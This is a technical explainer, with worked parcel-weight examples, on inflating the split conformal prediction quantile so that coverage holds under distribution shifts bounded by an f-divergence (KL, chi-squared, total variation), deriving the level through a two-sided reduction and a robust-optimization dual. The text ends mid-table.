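# Worst-case quantile inflation for conformal prediction over f-divergence balls

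## What does split conformal prediction guarantee, and what is an f-divergence ball?

Conformal prediction turns a model's single prediction into a set of candidate labels. If the user chooses 90% coverage, the sets are guaranteed to contain the true label at least 90% of the time, even if the model fits badly. This guarantee requires the new data to come from the same source as the calibration data. If a hospital starts admitting a different kind of patient, coverage can fall below 90% without any visible sign.

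Worst-case quantile inflation restores the coverage guarantee for distribution shifts of limited size. Ordinary conformal prediction uses a quantile of past errors as its threshold, close to the 90th percentile for 90% coverage. The inflated version uses a higher percentile of the same errors. The increase depends only on the miscoverage α that the user tolerates, a convex function f that defines the difference between two distributions, and a bound ρ on that difference. It does not depend on the model or the shape of the error distribution. *Robust Validation*, by Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, sets out this construction for conformal prediction. The paper circulated from 2020 and appeared in the Journal of the American Statistical Association in 2024.

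### Split conformal prediction

The construction builds on split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and co-authors introduced in 2002. The procedure trains a model on one part of a pool of labelled examples and holds out the remaining n examples as the calibration set, so that the model's errors on them resemble its errors on new data. Errors on the training examples would be too small, because models overfit.

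A score function s(x, y) measures how badly a label y fits an input x. For a model that predicts a number, the usual score is the absolute error, |y − prediction|. For a classifier, the score can be the negative of the model's estimated probability of y. Coverage holds for any choice of score, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes that choice as the most important decision in practice, since a poor score produces large, uninformative sets.

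The rest is arithmetic. The user computes the score of each calibration example, sorts the n scores and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold q̂, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input x, the prediction set contains every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q̂.

Suppose that a model estimates the weight of parcels from photographs, and that its absolute errors on twenty held-out parcels, in kilograms and in sorted order, are

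0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0, 3.5, 4.8.

For α = 0.1 the formula gives k = ⌈21 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈18.9⌉ = 19, so the threshold is 3.5. If the model predicts that the next parcel weighs 18 kg, the prediction set runs from 14.5 to 21.5 kg.

The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new parcel's score along with the twenty calibration scores, which is why the threshold is the 19th smallest calibration score even though 90% of twenty is eighteen. The argument for coverage uses only ranks and assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to have any of the 21 ranks. It is at or below the 19th smallest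 calibration score exactly when its rank among the 21 is 19 or lower, which has probability 19/21, or 90.5%. With the 18th smallest score as the threshold, the probability would be 18/21, or 85.7%, which is below the 90% target.

The same reasoning works for every n and any form of error distribution. Under exchangeability, coverage is at least 1 − α. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without ties it equals k/(n + 1), which exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties can only increase coverage.

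When k exceeds the number of calibration scores, the convention is to set the threshold to infinity, so that the prediction set contains every possible label. This happens with eight scores and α = 0.1, because k is ⌈8.1⌉ = 9 and there is no ninth score. The twenty parcels are enough for 90% or 95% coverage but not for 99%, where k would be 21. Any method that raises the quantile level therefore needs more calibration scores for a finite threshold.

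### Marginal coverage, and what a shift does to it

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that its probability averages over both the new example and the draw of the calibration set. Coverage can therefore be uneven across inputs. If half of the parcels are boxes and half are soft bags, sets that cover 98% of the boxes and 82% of the bags satisfy a 90% guarantee.

Coverage also varies from one calibration set to another. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent draws without ties, coverage given the calibration scores follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. With twenty scores this is Beta(19, 2), whose standard deviation is about 6 percentage points. Roughly 7% of calibration sets of that size would yield a threshold with true coverage below 80%. With 1,000 scores the standard deviation drops to just under one percentage point.

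Uneven coverage becomes a practical problem when the mix of inputs changes. If the depot starts to receive four bags for every box, coverage falls to 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 82% = 85.2%, even though the threshold and the model's performance on each kind of parcel are unchanged. The rank argument no longer applies, because the new score tends to rank higher than a calibration score would. The relation between input and label can also change while the inputs look the same, for example if customers pack heavier goods in the same boxes.

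Either change affects coverage only through the distribution of the score. Let the calibration distribution P0 be the distribution of scores on the held-out data, and let the test distribution P be the distribution of scores on new data. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when the true label's score S is at most the threshold q, so coverage on the new data is P(S ≤ q). Determining how low this coverage can fall requires a measure of how far P is from P0.

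### The f-divergence

Ali and Silvey, Csiszár, and Morimoto independently introduced the f-divergences in the early 1960s, as Sason (2018), in *On f-Divergences*, recounts. Each starts from a generator, a convex function f with f(1) = 0. For distributions with finitely many outcomes i, the divergence of P from P0 is

D_f(P‖P0) = Σ p0(i) · f( p(i) / p0(i) ),

and for continuous distributions an integral over densities replaces the sum. The ratio t = p(i)/p0(i) is the factor by which outcome i has become more or less common. The generator assigns a cost to each ratio, and the divergence is the average cost under P0. If the two distributions agree, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. Since the ratios average to 1 under P0 when P puts no mass outside the outcomes of P0, convexity rules out a negative total.

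A pair of two-outcome distributions shows how the common generators compare. Suppose a score exceeds some threshold with probability 0.1 under P0 and 0.2 under P. The ratio of P to P0 is then 0.2/0.1 = 2 above the threshold and 0.8/0.9 = 8/9 at or below it.

| Divergence | Generator f(t) | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | t log t | 0.8 log(8/9) + 0.2 log 2 | 0.044 |
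| Chi-squared | ½(t − 1)² | ½ [0.9 × (1/9)² + 0.1 × 1²] | 0.056 |
| Total variation | ½\|t − 1\| | ½ [0.9 × (1/9) + 0.1 × 1] | 0.100 |

Total variation is the easiest to interpret. In this normalisation it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P0 give to any one event, which here is the 10 percentage points between 90% and 80%. KL and chi-squared have no such direct interpretation, but they nearly coincide for small shifts because both generators have second derivative 1 at t = 1. If P had probabilities 0.89 and 0.11, KL would be 0.00054 and chi-squared 0.00056. They differ more when rare outcomes become common, since (t − 1)² grows much faster than t log t.

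The f-divergence ball of radius ρ is the set of all test distributions P with D_f(P‖P0) ≤ ρ. Interpreting ρ requires knowing the generator f. For example, at ρ = 0.05, the shift from 0.9 to 0.8 lies inside the KL ball but outside the chi-squared and total-variation balls.

### Conventions for the radius

Some papers include the factor ½ in the generator and others omit it, so a radius taken from one paper can be wrong by a factor of two in another's formula. Sason uses (t − 1)² for chi-squared and |t − 1| for total variation, which give 0.111 and 0.2 in the example above. *Limit distribution theory for f-Divergences* (2022) also leaves chi-squared unhalved. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, halve total variation but not chi-squared. From here on, ρ refers to the generators in the table, so a chi-squared radius of 0.1 under (t − 1)² becomes 0.05. Logarithms are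 natural. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to a generator does not change the divergence, so ½(t² − 1) can replace ½(t − 1)² with the same ρ.

The order of the arguments also matters. The test distribution comes first, so the ratio is always test over calibration. Reversing the order in the example changes the KL value from 0.044 to 0.037 and the chi-squared value from 0.056 to 0.031, while total variation stays at 0.1. Swapping the arguments is the same as replacing f(t) with t·f(1/t), which turns t log t into −log t.

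For some shifts, the order of the arguments determines whether the divergence is finite. Suppose the test distribution P gives positive probability to a set of scores that has probability zero under P0. With P first, KL and chi-squared are then infinite, as *Limit distribution theory for f-Divergences* notes in its definitions, so no ball of finite radius contains P. This is because both generators are 1-coercive, which means that f(t)/t grows without bound as t does. For total variation, f(t)/t only approaches ½, so a total-variation ball can contain distributions that produce such scores. A KL ball with the order reversed can also contain some of them. A user who takes ρ from a source with the opposite order is therefore guarding against a different set of shifts.

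### The coverage aim

The task is to find the smallest threshold q such that

P(S ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α for every P with D_f(P‖P0) ≤ ρ.

We want the smallest threshold that gives at least 1 − α coverage under every distribution in the ball, because an infinite one would trivially cover everything. For one known test distribution P, the smallest such threshold is the (1 − α)-quantile of P. A threshold that works for the whole ball must be at least as large as the (1 − α)-quantile of each member, so the answer is the largest of these quantiles, called the worst-case quantile. The ball contains P0, so the worst-case quantile is never below the (1 − α)-quantile of P0. This treats P0 as known, but in practice the user has only n scores from it, and estimating the quantile from them requires raising the level slightly further.

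Papers describe the ball in two slightly different ways. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies the construction to safe planning, places it around the distribution of scores. Ai and Ren present the work of Cauchois and colleagues as a bound on the divergence between joint distributions of inputs and labels. A guarantee for the score ball covers both cases, because the score is a fixed function of the data once training is over, and applying a fixed function cannot increase an f-divergence (the data-processing inequality). If the divergence between two joint distributions is ρ, the divergence between their score distributions is therefore at most ρ.

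A ball around the joint distribution of inputs and labels does not distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in how labels depend on inputs. Ai and Ren argue that protecting against the worst joint shift can be overly conservative, because a user who already has the new inputs can estimate how their distribution has changed and reweight the calibration data. They reserve the worst-case treatment for changes in how labels depend on inputs, which unlabelled test data cannot reveal. Their argument is persuasive when many test inputs are available, but the plain ball requires only a radius and no test data.

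A KL ball of radius 0.05 around a continuous P0 contains a distribution under which a threshold set for 90% coverage delivers only 80%. Let q be the exact 90% quantile of P0, and let P be the distribution obtained by multiplying the probability of every score up to q by 8/9 and that of every score above q by 2. The total is still 1, since 0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 + 0.2, and the KL divergence of P from P0 is 0.044, as shown in the table.

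## Why does the worst case over the ball reduce to one higher quantile level?

The distribution in the KL example uses only two factors, one on each side of the threshold. The ball contains infinitely many more complicated distributions, but none achieves a given drop in coverage at a smaller divergence than a two-factor distribution does. This implies Proposition 1 of Cauchois and colleagues, which states that the worst-case quantile over the ball is an ordinary quantile of P0 at a higher level.

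### From a distribution to a single number

Let β = P0(S ≤ q) be the coverage of a fixed threshold q under the calibration distribution, and assume for now that 0 < β < 1. Under a test distribution P, the same threshold has coverage z = P(S ≤ q). How P spreads z among the scores up to q, or 1 − z among the scores above q, does not affect coverage.

It does make a difference to the divergence, so the search for the lowest coverage becomes a search for the cheapest way to reach each value of z. The natural candidate changes all scores on the same side of q by the same factor. Let P_z be the distribution that multiplies the P0-probability of every score up to q by z/β and that of every score above q by (1 − z)/(1 − β). Its total probability is z + (1 − z) = 1 and its coverage is z. Because the ratio of P_z to P0 takes only two values, the divergence has only two terms:

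h(β, z) = β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)).

This is also the divergence between two distributions on the outcomes "covered" and "not covered", one with coverage z and the other with coverage β.

Whenever h(β, z) ≤ ρ, the ball contains P_z, and coverage over the ball can fall to z. The smallest such z defines the worst-case coverage function:

g(β) = inf{ z ∈ [0, 1] : h(β, z) ≤ ρ }.

Worst-case coverage at q is therefore at most g(β). The other half of the proof shows that coverage is at least g(β) for every distribution in the ball.

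### Why nothing in the ball does worse

Take any P in the ball, with coverage z at q, and let r(s) be the ratio of P to P0 at the score s. The scores up to q have total probability β under P0 and z under P, so the average of r over them, weighted by P0, is z/β. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. These scores therefore contribute at least β f(z/β) to the divergence. By the same argument the scores above q contribute at least (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)), which gives

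D_f(P‖P0) ≥ h(β, z).

Since P lies in the ball, h(β, z) ≤ ρ. Then z belongs to the set whose infimum is g(β), so z ≥ g(β).

Cauchois and colleagues reach the same conclusion through the data-processing inequality. They use a Markov kernel, which is a rule that turns each score into a random new score. Their kernel replaces a score s by a fresh draw from P0, restricted to the side of q on which s lies. If the original scores come from P0, the new scores also follow P0, because the two sides keep their probabilities and each side has its original distribution. If the original scores come from P, a new score falls at or below q with probability z and otherwise looks like a draw from P0 on its side. Its distribution is exactly P_z. Applying one kernel to two distributions cannot increase their divergence, so

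D_f(P_z‖P0) ≤ D_f(P‖P0) ≤ ρ.

So for every P in the ball, the ball contains a distribution with the same coverage as P and a constant ratio on each side of q.

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, state the data-processing inequality for any function of the data, with a proof from Ali and Silvey. The redraw needs extra randomness, so it is not a function of the score alone, but it is a function of the score paired with an independent uniform random number. Adding that number to both distributions leaves the divergence unchanged. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also apply the inequality directly to the indicator of an event, which they call a reduction to Bernoulli distributions. For the event S ≤ q, this gives D_f(P‖P0) ≥ h(β, z). The kernel argument is longer, but it gives the distribution that replaces P explicitly.

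To see the effect of the redraw, suppose the parcel model's errors fall into four ranges and the threshold is 3 kg. The test distribution P below moves probability only from errors between 1 and 3 kg and only to errors above 4 kg.

| Error | P0 | P | P after the redraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 kg | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.477 |
| 1 to 3 kg | 0.400 | 0.358 | 0.381 |
| 3 to 4 kg | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.085 |
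| Above 4 kg | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.057 |
| Coverage at 3 kg | 0.900 | 0.858 | 0.858 |
| Chi-squared divergence from P0 | 0 | 0.0243 | 0.0098 |

Both shifts lower coverage to 85.8%, but the concentrated one has about two and a half times the divergence of the other. A ball of radius 0.01 contains the redrawn distribution but not P.

Two boundary cases remain. If β = 0, coverage is already 0, so it cannot fall. If β = 1 and the generator is 1-coercive, no distribution in the ball puts mass above q, so coverage stays at 1. The later version of Cauchois and colleagues' paper treats the two cases separately, which extends the proof to generators that are not 1-coercive, such as total variation.

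### The worst distribution for a chi-squared ball of radius 0.01

For the generator ½(t − 1)², the two terms of h combine into

h(β, z) = (β − z)² / (2β(1 − β)).

With β = 0.90 the denominator is 0.18, and the condition h ≤ 0.01 becomes (0.9 − z)² ≤ 0.0018. Coverage can therefore fall by at most √0.0018 ≈ 0.0424, which gives g(0.90) ≈ 0.858.

The distribution that reaches this value multiplies probabilities below the threshold by 0.8576/0.9 ≈ 0.953 and those above it by 0.1424/0.1 ≈ 1.424. Its divergence is

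½ [0.9 × 0.0471² + 0.1 × 0.4243²] ≈ ½ [0.002 + 0.018] = 0.01,

so it lies exactly on the edge of the ball. Nine tenths of the divergence comes from the tenth of the scores that lie above the threshold.

Few real shifts would look like this. The ratio jumps at q, so an error just above the threshold becomes 42% more common while an error just below it becomes 5% rarer. Smoother shifts of the same size do less harm. For example, suppose the ratio rises linearly with the score's percentile under P0, from 0.755 to 1.245. The chi-squared divergence is again 0.01, but coverage falls only to 87.8%. A distribution with a constant ratio on each side of q would reach that coverage with a divergence of 0.0027. The bound is exact for the ball as a whole, but a user who believes real shifts are smooth should expect coverage above it.

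The jump also moves with the threshold. The distribution that lowers coverage the most for a threshold at the 90th percentile of P0 differs from the one that does so at the 95th, so no single distribution in the ball is worst for every threshold.

### Properties of g

For the same ball, the function takes the following values.

| β | g(β) | Loss in percentage points | Ratio below q | Ratio above q |
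|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.429 | 7.1 | 0.859 | 1.141 |
| 0.80 | 0.743 | 5.7 | 0.929 | 1.283 |
| 0.90 | 0.858 | 4.2 | 0.953 | 1.424 |
| 0.95 | 0.919 | 3.1 | 0.968 | 1.616 |
| 0.99 | 0.976 | 1.4 | 0.986 | 2.407 |

As β approaches 1, coverage falls by fewer percentage points, but miscoverage grows by a larger factor. It rises from 10% to 14.2% in the third row and from 1% to 2.4% in the last. Even in a small ball, users who ask for very high coverage can therefore get more than twice the error rate they asked for.

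Taking z = β leaves P0 unchanged and gives a divergence of zero, so g(β) is at most β. The inequality is strict when ρ > 0 and 0 < β < 1, because f is continuous near 1 and a slight reweighting therefore has a divergence close to zero. A larger ρ admits more values of z, so g(β) never increases with ρ.

Convexity takes a little more work. The function β f(z/β) is the perspective of f, and it is convex in β and z jointly. To see this, average two points (β₁, z₁) and (β₂, z₂) with weights λ and 1 − λ, and write β̄ and z̄ for the averages. The ratio z̄/β̄ is itself a weighted average of z₁/β₁ and z₂/β₂, with weights λβ₁/β̄ and (1 − λ)β₂/β̄. Convexity of f then gives

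β̄ f(z̄/β̄) ≤ λβ₁ f(z₁/β₁) + (1 − λ)β₂ f(z₂/β₂).

The second term of h has the same form, with 1 − β and 1 − z in place of β and z, so h is jointly convex. In the 2020 version of their proof, Cauchois and colleagues write z instead of 1 − z in this term, an error they correct in the later version. Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove joint convexity for all f-divergences, and h is the two-outcome case.

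The points (β, z) with h(β, z) ≤ ρ therefore form a convex region in the plane. The function g is convex because its graph is the lower edge of that region.

Monotonicity is now a short step. Since g(0) = 0, convexity gives, for any β₁ < β₂,

g(β₁) ≤ (β₁/β₂) g(β₂) ≤ g(β₂).

The second inequality is strict when g(β₂) is positive, so g is strictly increasing wherever it is positive. Near β = 0, g can be flat at zero because the ball contains distributions that assign probability zero to a very rare event. In the chi-squared ball of radius 0.01, this happens for events of probability up to about 2%, far below the levels that matter for coverage.

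Because g is convex, it is continuous in the interior of its domain, so only the end point β = 1 needs checking. If f is 1-coercive, then for any fixed z below 1 the term (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) grows without bound as β approaches 1. Only values of z close to 1 stay within the radius, so g(β) approaches g(1) = 1. Without 1-coercivity, g(1) can be below 1, and then even a threshold that covers all of P0 has worst-case coverage below 1.

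### Inverting g to obtain the level

The inverse needs a definition that allows for the flat part:

g⁻¹(τ) = sup{ β ∈ [0, 1] : g(β) ≤ τ }.

The proof uses the fact that, for τ strictly between 0 and 1, g(β) ≥ τ exactly when β ≥ g⁻¹(τ). If g(β) ≥ τ, then g exceeds τ at every larger argument, so the supremum defining g⁻¹(τ) is at most β. If g(β) < τ, then β is below 1 and, by continuity, g stays below τ slightly to the right of β, so the supremum is larger than β.

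The worst-case quantile is the largest (1 − α)-quantile of any P in the ball. A number q is at least as large as the (1 − α)-quantile of P exactly when P(S ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α. It is therefore at least as large as all of these quantiles exactly when the lowest coverage over the ball, g(P0(S ≤ q)), is at least 1 − α. This gives

worst-case quantile = inf{ q : g(P0(S ≤ q)) ≥ 1 − α }
= inf{ q : P0(S ≤ q) ≥ g⁻¹(1 − α) }
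= Quantile(g⁻¹(1 − α); P0).

The first line uses the reduction to two sides, the second uses the equivalence, and the last uses the definition of a quantile. The inflated level g⁻¹(1 − α) is at least 1 − α because g(1 − α) ≤ 1 − α, so 1 − α belongs to the set whose supremum is g⁻¹(1 − α).

### Computing the level by binary search

Taken literally, the definition of the inverse asks for g at every β, with a search over z each time. Cauchois and colleagues remove the inner search. For a fixed β, the divergence h(β, z) is convex in z and equals zero at z = β, so it cannot rise as z moves up towards β. If β ≥ 1 − α, the cheapest way to bring coverage down to 1 − α or lower is therefore to stop at 1 − α exactly. Hence

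g⁻¹(1 − α) = sup{ β ∈ [1 − α, 1] : h(β, 1 − α) ≤ ρ }.

The inflated level is the highest starting coverage that a shift of divergence ρ can reduce to the target.

As β rises from 1 − α, h(β, 1 − α) starts at zero and never decreases, so the condition h ≤ ρ holds up to some point and fails beyond it. Binary search finds that point by testing the midpoint of the interval, keeping the upper half if the condition holds and the lower half otherwise, and repeating. These are the first five steps for chi-squared divergence with ρ = 0.01 and a target of 90%:

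| Midpoint β | h(β, 0.9) | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0263 | 0.9 to 0.95 |
| 0.925 | 0.0045 | 0.925 to 0.95 |
| 0.9375 | 0.0120 | 0.925 to 0.9375 |
| 0.93125 | 0.0076 | 0.93125 to 0.9375 |
| 0.934375 | 0.0096 | 0.934375 to 0.9375 |

After ten steps the interval is less than 0.0001 wide, and the search gives a level of 0.9349. The initial interval has width α and each step halves it, so an accuracy of ε takes about log₂(α/ε) steps, or 17 steps for one part in a million at α = 0.1. For chi-squared divergence a quadratic equation gives the level directly, but the search works for any generator that a computer can evaluate. The upper end of the final interval is the safer choice, since rounding the level down would slightly reduce coverage.

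The worst distribution multiplies probabilities below the new threshold by 0.963 and those above it by 1.536, lowering coverage from 93.49% under P0 to exactly 90%.

The worst-case loss of coverage is smaller at higher levels, so adding back the 4.24 points lost at the original threshold overshoots. A threshold at the resulting level, 94.24%, would keep about 90.9% coverage in the worst case, but the prediction sets would be larger than necessary.

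### What the level depends on

The function h depends on the calibration distribution only through β, the probability of one event. The search for the inflated level uses only α, f and ρ, so a user can compute the level before training a model or collecting any scores.

Another way to see this is to replace each score with its percentile under P0. If P0 is continuous, the percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever form P0 had. A strictly increasing change of scale doesn't change the ratios between P and P0, so it doesn't change the divergence either. Every continuous calibration distribution therefore leads to the same problem on the percentile scale, with the same answer.

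The threshold, however, depends strongly on P0. Moving from the 90% to the 93.49% quantile raises the threshold by 4%, from 0.90 to 0.935, if the scores are uniform between 0 and 1. The threshold rises by 19%, from 2.30 to 2.73, for an exponential distribution with mean 1, and by 54%, from 10 to 15.4, for a heavy-tailed distribution in which a score exceeds s with probability 1/s. The same protection therefore requires a larger increase in the threshold when the scores have a long tail than when large errors are rare and bounded.

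With tied scores, the threshold may not move. Suppose a score takes only the values 1, 2 and 3, and 94% of the calibration distribution lies at 1 or 2. The 90% quantile and the 93.49% quantile are then both 2. The formula is still correct, since worst-case coverage at a threshold of 2 is g(0.94) ≈ 90.6%. If only 92% of the scores lie at 1 or 2, worst-case coverage at 2 is 88.2%, and the threshold has to rise to 3.

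The reduction to one quantile level relies on a measure of shift that ignores distances between scores. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) defines the same worst-case quantile and worst-case coverage for a ball in which scores can also move by small distances. If every score can grow by 0.1 kg, the threshold must rise by at least 0.1 kg, and no quantile level fixed in advance guarantees that for every P0. Cauchois and colleagues meet the same difficulty with Wasserstein balls, which limit how far probability mass travels. For these balls, they solve a separate optimisation problem at each candidate threshold, using the distances between the scores and that threshold.

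### A ball on the data and a ball on the scores

Let Q0 be the joint distribution of inputs and labels from which the calibration data are drawn. Computing scores from the data cannot increase the divergence, so the inflated level also protects coverage under every joint distribution Q in a ball of radius ρ around Q0.

For 1-coercive generators, every distribution P in the score ball is the score distribution of some Q in the joint ball. To construct Q, let r(s) be the ratio of P to P0 and reweight each pair (x, y) under Q0 by r(s(x, y)). The scores of the reweighted pairs follow P. The divergence of Q from Q0 is the average of f(r(s(X, Y))) under Q0, which equals D_f(P‖P0), so Q is in the joint ball. The data-processing inequality gives the other direction, so the two balls produce the same score distributions and require the same quantile level. For a given threshold, the worst joint distribution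 makes all uncovered pairs more common by one factor and all covered pairs rarer by another.

Coverage also holds for a larger class of shifts than those in the joint ball. Suppose the depot's customers switch to a packaging colour that never occurred in the calibration data. The chi-squared or KL divergence of the new joint distribution from the old one is then infinite. But if the model's errors keep the same distribution, the divergence between the score distributions is zero and coverage does not change.

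A radius measured on the inputs can overstate how far coverage will fall. The depot's move from equal numbers of boxes and bags to four bags for every box lowers coverage from 90% to 85.2% and has a chi-squared divergence of 0.18 on the inputs. The worst-case coverage over a joint ball of radius 0.18 is only 72%, because the ball includes distributions that make every uncovered parcel 2.8 times as common, whether it is a box or a bag. A change in the mix alone cannot make uncovered parcels of one type more common without doing the same to covered parcels of that type. A drop from 90% to 85.2% requires a score divergence of only 0.0128, so the scores may have shifted much less than the inputs.

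Ai and Ren's method avoids part of this excess with the same function g. They place a ball around the label distribution at each input and take the g⁻¹(1 − α) quantile of calibration scores reweighted to match the new inputs. One level is enough because g is convex. If the threshold covers a fraction β(x) of labels at input x before the conditional shift, it covers at least g(β(x)) afterwards, and the average of g(β(x)) over the inputs is at least g of the average. If half the inputs are boxes and half are bags, each with a chi-squared radius of 0.01, coverage falls in the worst case from 98% to 96.0% for boxes and from 82% to 76.6% for bags. The average is then 86.3%, slightly above the value g(0.90) ≈ 85.8% for a joint ball of the same radius.

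## How does duality from robust optimization give the same formula?

Operations researchers derived the same rise in level several years before *Robust Validation*, while working on a different problem in distributionally robust optimization. This field studies decisions whose loss depends on a random quantity whose distribution is uncertain. The decision-maker considers a set of distributions, rather than assuming one, and either minimises the largest expected loss over the set or keeps it below a limit.

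Setting a conformal threshold fits this description. The decision is the threshold q, the loss is 1 when the new score exceeds q and 0 otherwise, and the expected loss is the miscoverage P(S > q). Since the lowest coverage over the ball is g(β), the largest miscoverage must be 1 − g(β).

### Worst-case miscoverage as a maximum over density ratios

Fix q and let a = P0(S > q) = 1 − β be the miscoverage under the calibration distribution, with 0 < a < 1. Write 1{S > q} for the loss, E0 for an average under P0, and L(s) for the ratio of P to P0 at the score s. The miscoverage under P is then E0[L·1{S > q}], and the worst case over the ball is the value of this problem:

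maximise E0[L·1{S > q}]
subject to L ≥ 0, E0[L] = 1 and E0[f(L)] ≤ ρ.

The first two constraints make L the density ratio of some distribution P, and the third places P in the ball. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) writes the f-divergence problem for a general loss in the same way and describes the maximiser as an adversarial reweighting of the data.

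When the problem is written in terms of L, the objective is linear and the constraints are convex, so the standard tools of convex optimization apply, even though L is a function with infinitely many values.

### From the Lagrangian to the dual

A Lagrangian moves constraints into the objective and attaches a price, or multiplier, to each. Let λ ≥ 0 be the multiplier for the divergence and η, which can have either sign, the multiplier for total probability. The Lagrangian is

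E0[L·1{S > q}] + λ(ρ − E0[f(L)]) + η(1 − E0[L]).

For any L that satisfies the constraints, the second term is at least zero and the third is exactly zero. The Lagrangian is therefore at least as large as the miscoverage. Collecting the terms that contain L gives

λρ + η + E0[ L·(1{S > q} − η) − λf(L) ].

Now drop the last two constraints and maximise over every L ≥ 0. This can only increase the value. Because the expression inside the average uses L at one score at a time, the maximisation splits into a separate problem at each score, with a single number t = L(s) to choose. The solution involves the convex conjugate of f,

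f*(s) = sup{ st − f(t) : t ≥ 0 },

which is the greatest height by which the line st rises above the graph of f. At a score with loss ℓ and for λ > 0, the largest value of t(ℓ − η) − λf(t) is λf*((ℓ − η)/λ). Hence, for every P in the ball,

P(S > q) ≤ λρ + η + λE0[ f*((1{S > q} − η)/λ) ].

This holds for every λ > 0 and every η. The dual problem minimizes the right-hand side over these two multipliers. At λ = 0, the limiting form gives only the trivial bound of 1.

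The loss equals 1 with probability a and 0 with probability 1 − a, so the average has two terms:

λρ + η + λ[ a f*((1 − η)/λ) + (1 − a) f*(−η/λ) ].

This calculation reduces an optimization over functions to one over two numbers. It also explains why the worst distribution has one constant factor on each side of the threshold q. The problem at each score depends on that score only through its loss, so if f is strictly convex, all scores above q receive one ratio and all scores up to q receive another.

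The steps before the two-term expression do not require the loss to be 0 or 1. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) quotes the dual for a general loss and credits it to Duchi and Namkoong. The formula printed there omits the expectation around f*, which is needed to keep the right-hand side from depending on the random outcome.

### When the bound is exact

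The inequality above is weak duality. Under strong duality, the smallest value of the right-hand side equals the worst-case miscoverage, so that

1 − g(1 − a) = inf over λ ≥ 0 and η of λρ + η + λE0[ f*((1{S > q} − η)/λ) ].

For a convex problem with a bounded loss, strong duality holds if some L satisfies the divergence constraint strictly. L = 1 leaves P0 unchanged and has divergence zero, so strong duality holds for any positive radius, provided that f is finite near 1, as it is for all three generators used here.

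Ben-Tal and co-authors proved strong duality for discrete reference distributions in 2013. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives a duality theorem for balls restricted to distributions that put no mass where P0 has none. This restriction excludes no distributions if the generator is 1-coercive. For total variation it excludes some, but they change the worst-case miscoverage only when a is zero.

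At the optimum, λ is the rate at which worst-case miscoverage rises with ρ. If the generator has slope zero at t = 1, the worst distribution makes outcomes with a loss above the other multiplier, η, more common and those with a loss below it rarer. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to the generator shifts η but leaves λ and the bound unchanged.

### The three divergences

For chi-squared, with f(t) = ½(t − 1)², the best t in the definition of f* is 1 + s when s ≥ −1. For smaller s the constraint t ≥ 0 takes effect and the best t is 0. This gives

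f*(s) = s + s²/2 for s ≥ −1, and f*(s) = −½ for s < −1.

If both arguments of f* are at least −1, the two-term expression simplifies to

a + λρ + [ a(1 − a) + (a − η)² ] / (2λ).

The best η is a. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero then gives λ = √(a(1 − a)/(2ρ)), and substituting it back gives

worst-case miscoverage = min(1, a + √(2ρa(1 − a))).

The minimum with 1 matters only when a ≥ 1/(1 + 2ρ), which corresponds to the flat part of g near β = 0.

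For a = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the formula gives a worst-case miscoverage of 14.24%, which agrees with g(0.90) ≈ 0.858. The multiplier λ is 2.12, so increasing ρ from 0.010 to 0.011 should add about 0.21 percentage points, and evaluating the formula at 0.011 confirms this. Because of the square root, miscoverage rises fastest when ρ is small. The first 0.01 of radius adds 4.24 percentage points, and the next 0.01 adds 1.76.

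For KL, with f(t) = t log t, the best t is e^(s−1) and f*(s) = e^(s−1). For a fixed λ, the best η makes the average ratio equal to 1. Substituting it leaves a problem in one variable:

worst-case miscoverage = inf over λ > 0 of λρ + λ log(1 + a(e^(1/λ) − 1)).

This formula has no closed-form solution, but a numerical value is easy to check. For a = 0.0629, ρ = 0.01 and λ = 1.98, e^(1/λ) is 1.657, so the argument of the logarithm is 1 + 0.0629 × 0.657 = 1.0413 and its logarithm is 0.0405. The bound is 1.98 × (0.01 + 0.0405) ≈ 0.10. A threshold that 6.29% of calibration scores exceed therefore keeps miscoverage at or below 10% throughout a KL ball of radius 0.01.

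The KL multiplier λ is also the reciprocal of the increase in the log-odds of a miss. The worst distribution multiplies probabilities above the threshold by 1.59 and those below it by 0.96, which raises the odds of a miss from 0.067 to 0.111. This is an increase by a factor of 1.655, whose logarithm is 0.504, or 1/λ.

For total variation, with f(t) = ½|t − 1|, the conjugate is infinite when s exceeds ½, because the line st then outpaces the generator forever. Otherwise f*(s) is the larger of s and −½. A finite bound requires (1 − η)/λ ≤ ½, so η must be at least 1 − λ/2, and the smallest allowed η is optimal. The dual objective becomes 1 − λ(1 − a − ρ) for λ between 0 and 1, and a + λρ for larger λ. Its minimum is at λ = 1 if a + ρ < 1 and at λ = 0 if a + ρ > 1, hence

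worst-case miscoverage = min(1, a + ρ).

Because the optimal multiplier is 1, each extra point of radius lowers coverage by one point. In terms of coverage, the formula is g(β) = max(0, β − ρ), which is the form *When Environments Shift* gives for this generator.

| Divergence | f*(s) | Worst case at a = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 |
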